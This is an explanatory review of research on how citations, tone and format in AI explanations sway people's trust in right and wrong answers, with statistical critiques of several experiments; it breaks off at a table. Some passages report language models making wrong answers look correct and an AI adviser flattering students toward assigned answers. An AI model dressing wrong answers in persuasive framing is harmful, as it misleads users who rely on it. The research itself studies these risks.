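# How evidence, tone and format in AI explanations change whether people accept the answer

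## What does it mean to accept an AI's answer because of how it is explained?

An AI system such as a chatbot usually replies to a question with an answer and an explanation, which is the text or graphics that support the answer. The explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction run experiments to learn which features of an explanation make people believe an answer, and whether those features are just as convincing when the answer is wrong. Many of their ideas come from research on persuasion in the 1970s and 1980s, and from studies of why pilots, ships' crews and factory operators trust automatic equipment too much or too little.

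Suppose a person asks which planet is hotter, Mercury or Venus, and the AI answers Mercury. That is wrong: Mercury is closer to the Sun, but Venus has a thick atmosphere that traps heat. The AI could leave the explanation bare and add only that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun. It could give the same reason with a footnote to an astronomy textbook. Or it could give the same reason warmly, praising the question and assuring the person that lots of people wonder about this. All three versions rest on the same bad argument. They differ in framing, which is the choice of evidence, tone and format in an explanation while the answer stays the same. A neat diagram of the planets' orbits would be another framing. (Fan, Zhang and Yuan later varied evidence, tone and format within one experiment.)

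Now suppose that 40 in 100 people believe the bare version and 55 in 100 believe the version with the footnote. On balance, 15 in every 100 people accepted the answer because of its framing, but nobody can tell which 15 because the evidence is a difference between groups. Asking people directly doesn't help much. Sundar (2008) notes in *The MAIN Model*, an account of how people judge digital media, that people who accept a message because of a surface feature can seldom name the feature and report only that the message feels credible.

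In *Rhetorical XAI*, Liu, Su and Lease (2025) apply Aristotle's three modes of persuasion to AI explanations. Logos is the appeal to reasoning, ethos the appeal to the speaker's credibility, and pathos the appeal to emotion. In the Mercury example, closeness to the Sun is logos, the textbook footnote is mostly ethos, and the reassurance is pathos. The appeals can work against each other. For example, a genuine diamond ring may look fake if the person offering it is in severe financial trouble. Liu and colleagues argue that an explanation describes how an AI works and also serves as an argument for using it at all. They see legitimate uses for this, as well as the risk of "dark patterns", interface designs that deceive users for someone else's benefit. Their review sorts designs into types, so it doesn't measure how strongly each appeal persuades people.

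### Two routes to persuasion

The footnote is hard to classify because it can work differently for different readers. The general theory in Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) allows for this. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thinking about the information relevant to an issue. On what they call the central route, a person weighs the arguments in a message, while on the peripheral route, the person responds to a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker, without examining the arguments. Which route someone takes depends on motivation (whether the issue matters to them) and ability (whether they know enough to judge and can concentrate). As either one falls, cues influence the person more and arguments influence them less.

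In this theory, any feature of a message can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how hard a person thinks. The footnote in the Mercury case is an argument for a reader who opens the textbook, where the mistake would become clear, but only a cue for a reader who just notices that there is a footnote. It can also make someone think less hard if they see it and conclude that checking is unnecessary. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that opinions formed by weighing arguments will last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more than opinions based on cues.

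Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the main idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recorded report arguing for a compulsory exam before graduation. Half read that the exam might be introduced the next year, so they would have to take it themselves. The other half read that it was ten years off. Some recordings gave strong arguments with statistics, while others gave weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic post. The experimenters said the report came from either a national commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

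Among the students who might face the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 points on a standardised attitude scale, and the commission was more persuasive than the high-school class by only about 0.1. Among the students with nothing at stake, argument strength made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7. In that second group, weak arguments from the commission were somewhat more persuasive than strong arguments from the schoolchildren, though that gap was small enough to be chance.

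Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made a similar distinction a year earlier, in work that grew into the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing means working through the content of a message. Heuristic processing means applying a rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "people generally agree with people they like". Such rules save effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to drop them when getting the judgment right matters. In the first of two experiments, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's manner made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something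 else were influenced by the administrator's manner but not by the number of arguments.

Petty and colleagues objected that counting arguments takes no thought, so even the attentive students may have been following a cue. Their own experiment therefore held the number of arguments at eight and varied the quality. The objection also applies to AI explanations, which can easily run long. Sundar gives "length implies strength" as a typical rule of thumb, in which a reader sees at a glance that a text is long and concludes that its case is strong.

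Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) point out that the two theories both assume two qualitatively different modes of persuasion. Both theories also suggest that the framing of an AI's answer should matter most when the stakes are low or the reader can't judge the answer. The second condition is more troubling because people often ask an AI about things they don't know. Petty and Cacioppo state that even a highly motivated person may have to rely on cues if they lack the ability to assess a message, so high stakes protect readers only partially.

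A heuristic cue is a surface feature that people use as a shortcut for judging quality, and using one can be reasonable. The rule "texts with footnotes tend to be sound" works as long as footnotes take effort and careful writers supply more of them. But a language model can attach a footnote to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with style in general. Models can state fabrications in the fluent, confident language they use for facts, and readers may then mistake polish for reliability.

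### The machine heuristic and calibrated trust

The speakers in these early experiments were human, whereas Sundar's theory covers machine sources. In it, features of a technology act as cues that trigger rules of thumb, provided that the person notices the cue, has the rule ready in memory, and finds it relevant to the situation. One such rule is the machine heuristic. In Sundar's original wording, which Waddell (2026) quotes, it was the belief that if a machine chose a news story, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. Later work extended the rule to security and trustworthiness. In Sundar and Kim's (2019) *Machine Heuristic*, 160 people made airline reservations and were more willing to reveal credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. In Penn State's account of the study, Sundar says that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not already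 hold this belief about machines.

This suggests that explanations that remind people a machine did the work, such as "the algorithm calculated this", should raise acceptance among people who think machines are objective, on questions that seem to call for objectivity, but should have little effect on anyone else.

How much trust is right is a separate question, which Lee and See (2004) address for automatic equipment in *Trust in automation*. Their review describes people trusting equipment too much and too little. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain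 and they have something to lose. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

Besides asking whether trust is right on average, Lee and See ask how sharply it distinguishes a more capable system from a less capable one (resolution) and whether it changes with the system's capability from one function or moment to the next (specificity). A person who knows that an AI is right 70% of the time and trusts every answer exactly 70% is well calibrated on average but cannot tell which answers to reject.

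Lee and See argue that trust guides people's decisions most when a system is too complex to understand fully. People then rely on what they can learn about how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. An explanation appears to tell them how it works. Explanations help people judge when to trust the system if they are more convincing for right answers than for wrong ones. If they are equally convincing for both, they raise trust without making the system any better.

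### Reasons that carry no information

One way to isolate the effect of an explanation's form is to give people a reason that contains no information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) did this at a library photocopier in New York, in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

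| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and start paying attention to the reason once agreeing would inconvenience them. This fits the theories of Chaiken and of Petty and Cacioppo well, though the data may not justify so close a fit. Each cell of the table holds only 15 to 25 people, and an experimenter who knew the hypothesis ran half the sessions.

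In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the results for both kinds of favour. Agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason therefore added 12.5 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 11. The 33-point jump for small favours has a standard error of 14, so it is a little more than two standard errors from zero, but it is one of several comparisons the researchers could have picked out. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) ran three further studies at copying machines, with somewhat different wording, and did not reproduce the result. People in the first of them agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and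 colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the popular version of the study, in which people agree because they hear the word "because", whatever reason follows it.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They gave 30 people in Germany, all with a background in IT, a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones about calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

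Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. In the group with empty explanations 9 agreed, and in the group with real ones all 10 did, 6 of them strongly. Two people without explanations agreed that they felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with 8 who got empty explanations and 6 who got real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while 4 people in each of the other groups did.

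Eiband and colleagues report these counts without statistical tests because the groups are so small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for four salads against none, so the difference could be due to chance. In one of the "empty" explanations, people read that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although the reason is empty, the promise of the best result is not, and all four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. The phrase about the algorithm is also a plain cue for the machine heuristic. The study makes it plausible that an empty explanation can raise trust in software, but it cannot show how much of the rise came from the form of an explanation alone.

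Later results are mixed. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes an online experiment with 162 people and an unreliable system. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust higher than those who saw only the predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with plausible but bogus explanations. The two studies used different tasks and measured different things.

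### Four measures of acceptance

Experiments on AI explanations mostly use one or more of four measures. Perceived credibility is how believable a person rates an answer, usually on a questionnaire scale. Self-reported trust is how much a person says they would rely on the answer or the system. Reliance is how often a person's final decision follows the AI's answer, and following it when it is wrong is overreliance. Discrimination is the difference between how often a person follows right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. The diet app study used trust ratings and a single choice of meal, but no meal was wrong, so it could not measure overreliance or discrimination.

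The first two measures record opinions and the last two record behaviour, and people don't always act on their opinions. Lee and See mention workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own abilities as factors that can intervene. Someone may find the Mercury explanation believable and still answer Venus because they remember it from school. Conversely, Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload or explore what a system can do, and none of these requires much trust. Questionnaires also often ask about the system as a whole, whereas a decision concerns one answer. These are reasons to treat studies of decisions separately from studies of ratings.

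Even two behavioural measures can give conflicting results. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right. A person who rejects a wrong answer therefore ends up with the right one. When people see only the AI's answer, they follow 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. When they also see a persuasive explanation, they follow 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

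| | Answer alone | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Acceptance: all answers followed, out of 100 | 71 | 84 |
| Accuracy: correct final decisions, out of 100 | 71 (56 + 15) | 72 (63 + 9) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 20 points |

Acceptance rises by 13 because people accept 7 right answers that they would have rejected and 6 wrong ones that they would have caught. Accuracy therefore rises by only 1, and discrimination falls by a third. A researcher could truthfully report that the explanation made people rely on the AI much more, that it barely changed their performance, or that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

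The small gain in accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of questions it gets right, the explanation changes accuracy by 10p − 20(1 − p) percentage points, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. If the AI were right on 60% of questions, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 68% to 66%. If it were right on 90%, accuracy would rise from 77% to 84%, although a person who followed that AI blindly would score 90%. A persuasive explanation can therefore look helpful in a study with a strong AI and harmful in a study with a weak one, even though people respond to it in the same way.

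Discrimination is a difference between two percentages, so it has to shrink as both approach 100, and a person who accepts everything scores zero even if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. On its usual index of ability, the people in the example fall only from 0.84 to 0.76, so most of the change is in how readily they accept an answer. This matters when choosing a remedy, because someone who has stopped looking for errors needs different help from someone who cannot see them.

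## What happens when evidence, tone and format are varied in one experiment?

An experiment must vary more than one feature of an explanation to show whether a citation matters more than a friendly tone, or whether the two interfere with each other. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied four features at once. They recruited 205 adults from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation for it. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust each time from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The survey took about 45 minutes.

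The questions came from MMLU, a standard test of what language models know about academic and professional subjects. A language model wrote the explanations, mostly between 75 and 200 words long, to support either the right answer or a wrong one. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) had already found that when models were asked to explain a wrong answer, they made it look correct to both people and other language models, often by reframing the question or mentioning only the details that supported it.

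Fan and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of explanation do this best. They built theirs from the following options.

| Feature | Plain version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Simple rationale | What would change if the facts were different; which factors mattered most; an analogy or example; step-by-step reasoning; admitting uncertainty; recasting the question |
| Evidence | General concepts | Citations and statistics; equations or proofs |
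| Tone | Neutral | Flattering; empathetic |
| Format | Plain prose | Visual emphasis, such as bold type, bullet points or tables |

Taking one option from each row gives 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 combinations. Before the survey, another language model rated how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and the researchers removed the lowest-rated ones after a manual check. The experiment therefore tested explanations that already looked convincing, so ordinary AI output may persuade people less.

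### Trust in right and wrong answers

The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a combination of features s, Fan and colleagues define it as

ΔT(q, s) = (mean trust in the wrong answer to q, explained with s) − (mean trust in the correct answer to q, with a benign explanation)

A benign explanation is a valid explanation for the correct answer. The gap is people's trust in wrong answers minus their trust in correct ones. It is well below zero if people can tell right answers from wrong ones, zero if they trust both equally, and positive if they trust the wrong answers more.

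| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Share of correct-answer ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Trust in AI | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| All ratings | 100% | 100% | about 4.4 | about 4.8 | about −0.4 |

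Fan and colleagues emphasise the top row and conclude that people trust wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. Across all ratings, though, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, and nearly all of that difference came from people who relied on their own knowledge.

The top row is also a selected group. Someone who knows that Venus is hotter than Mercury and sees an AI argue for Mercury will probably give a low rating and say that they relied on their own knowledge, which excludes their rating from the top row. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who did not notice the mistake. The stated reasons may also be unreliable, since people can seldom name the feature that persuaded them, as Sundar noted. Finally, participants rated how much they trusted the explanation, but Fan and colleagues interpret the score as willingness to rely on the answer.

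People who said they went by the explanation got almost no help from it in telling right answers from wrong ones. Among them, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of correct answers runs from −0.05 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and even the top of that range is small.

Two of the paper's summary claims are too strong. The average gap is negative by Fan and colleagues' own formula, and positive only for some subjects and for hard questions, yet they write that a positive gap emerges. They also stress that wrong answers receive the vast majority of the trust that correct ones do, about 92% across all ratings. But the scale starts at 1, so an answer that everyone gave the lowest rating would still score about a fifth as high as correct ones.

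### Which features did best

People trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those with general concepts in nearly every subject, and the top two combinations both used citations and statistics. A neutral tone mostly beat flattery and empathy, especially in biology and medicine, mathematics, and law, with smaller differences in business and politics. Visual emphasis made a clear difference only in mathematics, where it beat plain prose.

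The most persuasive kind of reasoning depended on the subject. In the sciences and medicine, a simple rationale did about as well as any other kind. Analogies, examples and lists of the deciding factors did better in business, politics, law and mathematics. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most persuasive wrong explanations resemble expert writing, with sources, a dispassionate tone and the style of reasoning that suits the subject.

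To support this, they rank the combinations by average gap and list the ten best and ten worst at preserving trust in wrong answers. Counting the features in those lists shows a less clear pattern.

| | Ten most persuasive | Ten least persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering tone | 2 | 4 |
| Empathetic tone | 2 | 0 |
| Citations and statistics | 4 | 0 |
| Equations or proofs | 5 | 10 |
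| General concepts | 1 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues point out that a neutral tone dominates the top of the ranking, but it is just as common at the bottom. An empathetic tone does better in this ranking, appearing twice among the best and never among the worst.

Combinations with equations make up half of the top ten and all of the bottom ten, which small samples can explain. The analysis covers 5,659 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 per combination if spread evenly. But equations appeared only on mathematics questions, which account for 826 of those ratings. If a third of the 826 came with equations, the 42 combinations that include them averaged six or seven ratings each. Individual ratings typically differ from the mean by about 1.9 points, so the average of seven has a standard error of about 0.7. Averages that noisy tend to land at both ends of a ranking even if equations have no effect.

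The individual entries also look noisy. A simple rationale with equations and a neutral tone has a gap of +0.61 in plain prose and −1.28 with visual emphasis, although visual emphasis is supposed to help in mathematics. Another combination appears twice among the ten worst, with different gaps, so at least one entry must be wrong.

The evidence for citations is better. Citations and general concepts each appeared in 42 combinations, across more than one subject, but four of the top ten combinations included citations and only one included general concepts. This fits the pattern across subjects. However, a combination's score depends partly on which questions it happened to accompany, and the questions differed a lot.

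### Hard questions and unfamiliar subjects

Trust depended heavily on the question. A language model rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 9, and Fan and colleagues sorted the ratings into three bands.

| | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
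| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On easy questions, people could tell right answers from wrong ones quite well, but on hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. Fan and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of themselves on hard questions and defer to the AI. This matches Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that people rely on cues when they can't assess an argument. But if people had only become more deferential, their trust in correct answers should have risen too, and it fell by almost half a point. People also seem to have lost the ability to tell which answers were wrong.

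Fan and colleagues propose that subjects differ because people accept wrong answers more readily in fact-driven fields, where an explanation can sound authoritative, than in fields that call for logic or interpretation. That doesn't fit history very well, since a history exam is full of facts. People may know more about history and politics than about medicine, and the medical questions may also have been harder. Fan and colleagues analyse difficulty and subject separately, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

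A lack of medical knowledge alone doesn't explain the positive gaps, where people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Someone who knows nothing about medicine should trust both equally, which gives a gap of zero. People must have found something about the wrong answers or their explanations more appealing. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, which could be enough to produce the gaps. The explanations for wrong answers may also have had more persuasive framing than those for correct ones.

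Most of the paper's significance tests treat all ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 40. This matters less for comparing right and wrong answers, because everyone rated both. The pattern also stayed the same in the analysis of difficulty, where Fan and colleagues accounted for repeated ratings by the same person. They did not account for repeated ratings of the same question, so a few unusually tempting wrong answers could make a whole subject look risky.

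### Who trusted the wrong answers

Fan and colleagues describe younger people, less educated people and people who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable, but each claim needs qualifying.

People with at least a bachelor's degree trusted wrong answers 0.51 to 0.59 points less than correct ones, compared with 0.26 points less for those who had finished high school and 0.19 for those with some college or an associate degree. Fan and colleagues call this resistance, but the graduates differed mainly in trusting correct answers more, at 4.85 to 4.97 compared with 4.63 and 4.73 for the other two groups. Average trust in wrong answers was almost the same at every level of education, from 4.34 to 4.54.

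Participants aged 18 to 24 had a gap of only −0.14, which could be chance, while every older group had a gap of about half a point or more. Many of the youngest participants were probably students who had not yet finished a degree, so the effects of age and education are hard to separate. Older participants were not generally more sceptical. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers more than any other age group did, at 4.75, but they also gave correct answers the highest rating, at 5.32. People aged 65 or over had the largest gap, −1.07, but they gave only 141 ratings of wrong answers, which at 30 per person means about five people.

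| Attitude to AI before the survey | Approximate number of people | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly trust | 5 | 4.61 | 5.78 | −1.17 |
| Somewhat trust | 79 | 4.80 | 5.12 | −0.32 |
| Neutral | 65 | 4.33 | 4.67 | −0.34 |
| Somewhat distrust | 35 | 3.86 | 4.40 | −0.54 |
| Strongly distrust | 4 | 3.65 | 3.60 | +0.05 |

People who trusted AI more were more vulnerable in the sense that they rated wrong answers higher than distrustful people did. But they also rated correct answers higher, so they weren't necessarily worse at telling the two apart. On the study's own measure, people who strongly trusted AI were the best at this and people who strongly distrusted it couldn't do it at all, but each of those groups had only four or five people, so neither result means much. The three middle groups are large enough to take seriously. In those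 groups, people who trusted AI more also trusted its wrong answers more, but the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers showed no steady trend.

### The comparison with no explanation

Fan and colleagues describe the benign explanations in two ways. They define the gap using benign explanations that have no framing strategy, but they describe the experiment as giving right and wrong answers explanations built from the same template, with everything else identical.

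If the correct answers came with plain explanations, the gap (trust in wrong answers minus trust in correct ones) mixes the effect of being wrong with the effect of framing. If they came with the same framing as the wrong answers, the comparison is cleaner, but the gap can miss a feature that makes both kinds of answer more persuasive. Suppose adding a citation raises trust in wrong answers from 4 to 5 and in correct answers from 4.5 to 5.5. The gap stays at −0.5, even though the citation has made wrong answers more believable.

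Under either description, participants never saw an answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included that comparison. High-school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged whether an AI's answers to eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Three of the groups are relevant here. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

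| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's raw reasoning before it answered | 76% | 55% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, these explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5 points. The paper concludes that the explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgments, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance. If anything, people who saw explanations were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes it harder to assume that the explanations in Fan and colleagues' study were only harmful.

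Payment for accuracy may partly explain the difference. Fan and colleagues mention pay for taking part but no reward for good judgment, and people with little at stake tend to rely more on cues. They acknowledge that their participants were not professionals making consequential decisions, and that the tasks were short texts on a simple web page. There is no good reason to treat their estimates as a lower bound. They argue for one because real systems add richer displays and time pressure, but higher stakes and a chance to look things up could reduce misplaced trust, and the researchers had already removed the least convincing explanations.

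### Repeated exposure

Although three quarters of the answers were wrong, participants mostly did not become suspicious. Their trust in an answer depended on whether that answer was right, not on whether the previous one had been. Trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole survey. When participants rated their general trust in AI again at the end, 10.1% had moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and 10.9% had moved the other way.

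Fan and colleagues also report that trust falls as people detect more errors in a row. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detected error and close to 2 after ten in a row. But they count an error as detected whenever someone gives a rating of 1, 2 or 3. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row probably gives low ratings generally, so their eleventh is likely to be low too. Participants did differ considerably in their overall ratings. Trust may therefore be lower after long streaks because those participants were sceptical from the start, not because they lost trust along the way.

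In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback affects decisions. University students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. The researchers did not tell students which answers were wrong, which may be why the students learned so little.

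In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Jones and colleagues had chosen a last question that each student felt unsure about, which helps explain why so many switched.

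A third experiment gave the adviser a harder task, which was to talk students out of the correct answer they were most confident about. Only some students, chosen at random, received feedback. With feedback, the adviser persuaded 67% of students if it had previously been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The advisers in these experiments held a conversation and tried to win, so they were more forceful than a short written explanation. Their success was most closely associated with flattery, which did poorly in Fan and colleagues' study. But both studies found that people who see one wrong answer after another learn little from the experience alone.

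Jones and colleagues also found a mismatch between ratings and behaviour. In the second experiment, students whose adviser had always been wrong rated its mistakes as more frequent than students with a reliable adviser did (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often. Fan and colleagues call their trust scores a behavioural measure, but their participants only rated answers and never had to choose one. A drop of 0.37 points in rated trust could mean that people reject many more wrong answers, or that they still accept nearly all of them but trust them slightly less.

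## Do citations make an answer more believable even when they are wrong?

Fan and colleagues found that people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those with general concepts, but the explanations also differed in content. To measure the effect of a citation alone, researchers have to add one to an answer and change nothing else. They also have to separate two kinds of error. An AI can give a wrong answer and cite a sound source that contradicts it, or give a right answer and cite a source that is broken, invented or about something else.

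### Naming sources in ordinary persuasion

Researchers tested citations in speeches and articles decades before chatbots existed. O'Keefe (1998), in *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect*, combined experiments that compared the same message with and without the names of its information sources. In 13 comparisons that changed nothing else, with 2,106 participants, messages that named their sources were more persuasive (average correlation 0.073, 95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.128). That is roughly the difference between 54% and 46% of people agreeing with a message. The effect on credibility was larger, at 0.169, but it rests on four comparisons and 553 people. Small effects are normal in this field. For example, *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) gives a correlation of about 0.10 for stating a conclusion outright instead of implying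 it.

Most of these experiments cited sources that people were likely to respect. Two experiments with weak sources had opposite results. In one, citing them seemed to make a message less persuasive than citing nobody, and in the other it made the message more persuasive. O'Keefe describes how either could happen. Readers who examine a poor source will think less of the argument, but readers who only notice that there is a source use it as a heuristic cue, so a false citation should work on them as well as a true one.

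People respond to the source when they can see who it is, as the students with little at stake did in the University of Missouri experiment. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Nohlen (2026) showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about the climate. Appeals to authority increased agreement with false statements relative to true ones, although the seven persuasion techniques in the study together reduced agreement. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 543 people read corrections of health misinformation. The corrections worked better when the researchers credited them to a government health authority rather than to a chatbot or nobody in particular.

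Doubts about a source can also fade. Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed studies of the "sleeper effect", in which people discount a message because its source is not credible, but find it more persuasive later. The effect appeared when both the arguments and the reason for doubt initially made a strong impression. It was stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message, as a reader would when discovering that a chatbot's citation is worthless. The AI experiments below all measured people's reactions within minutes, so they can't show whether this happens with AI answers.

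### One citation, five citations and random links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

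Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and moving the mouse over it showed a web address. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. The researchers called these citations valid, although the search only made them likely to be relevant. Other participants got addresses chosen at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

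Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations. People trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones. They also trusted answers to factual questions 0.37 points more than answers to other questions, which is about as large as the effect of valid citations.

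Trust was therefore only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with no citations (0.39 − 0.27, calculated before rounding). Ding and colleagues write that citations increased trust even when they were random, but they report no test of that comparison across all the answers. The standard error of the difference is at least about 0.1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

The true standard errors are probably larger than the published ones, because the analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, for instance, the true standard errors are nearly twice as large. The benefit of valid citations would then be just over two standard errors from zero, and the penalty for random ones would be less than two.

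Participants rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over one for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77%. This figure may overstate how often they checked, because it includes people who glanced at the address but never opened the page. Among people who saw five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over a longer row of numbers.

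People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they rated each answer after checking, so the data can't show whether checking lowered their trust or existing doubts led them to check. Ding and colleagues describe the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked the citations. However, their own theory implies that the doubts come first, because it draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. For example, someone who asks about their home town and gets a surprising answer may look at the citation because of that surprise, and would have given a low rating anyway.

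Ding and colleagues also compared the ratings people gave just before and just after they checked a citation. Trust in the answers that followed did not change significantly, even when the citation was random. To measure how checking affects trust, an experimenter would have to choose at random which answers people check.

### Links in AI search results

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read answers to the same nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, and was the same in every group. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings was the trust score. They also rated how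 willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| What participants saw | Compared with | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
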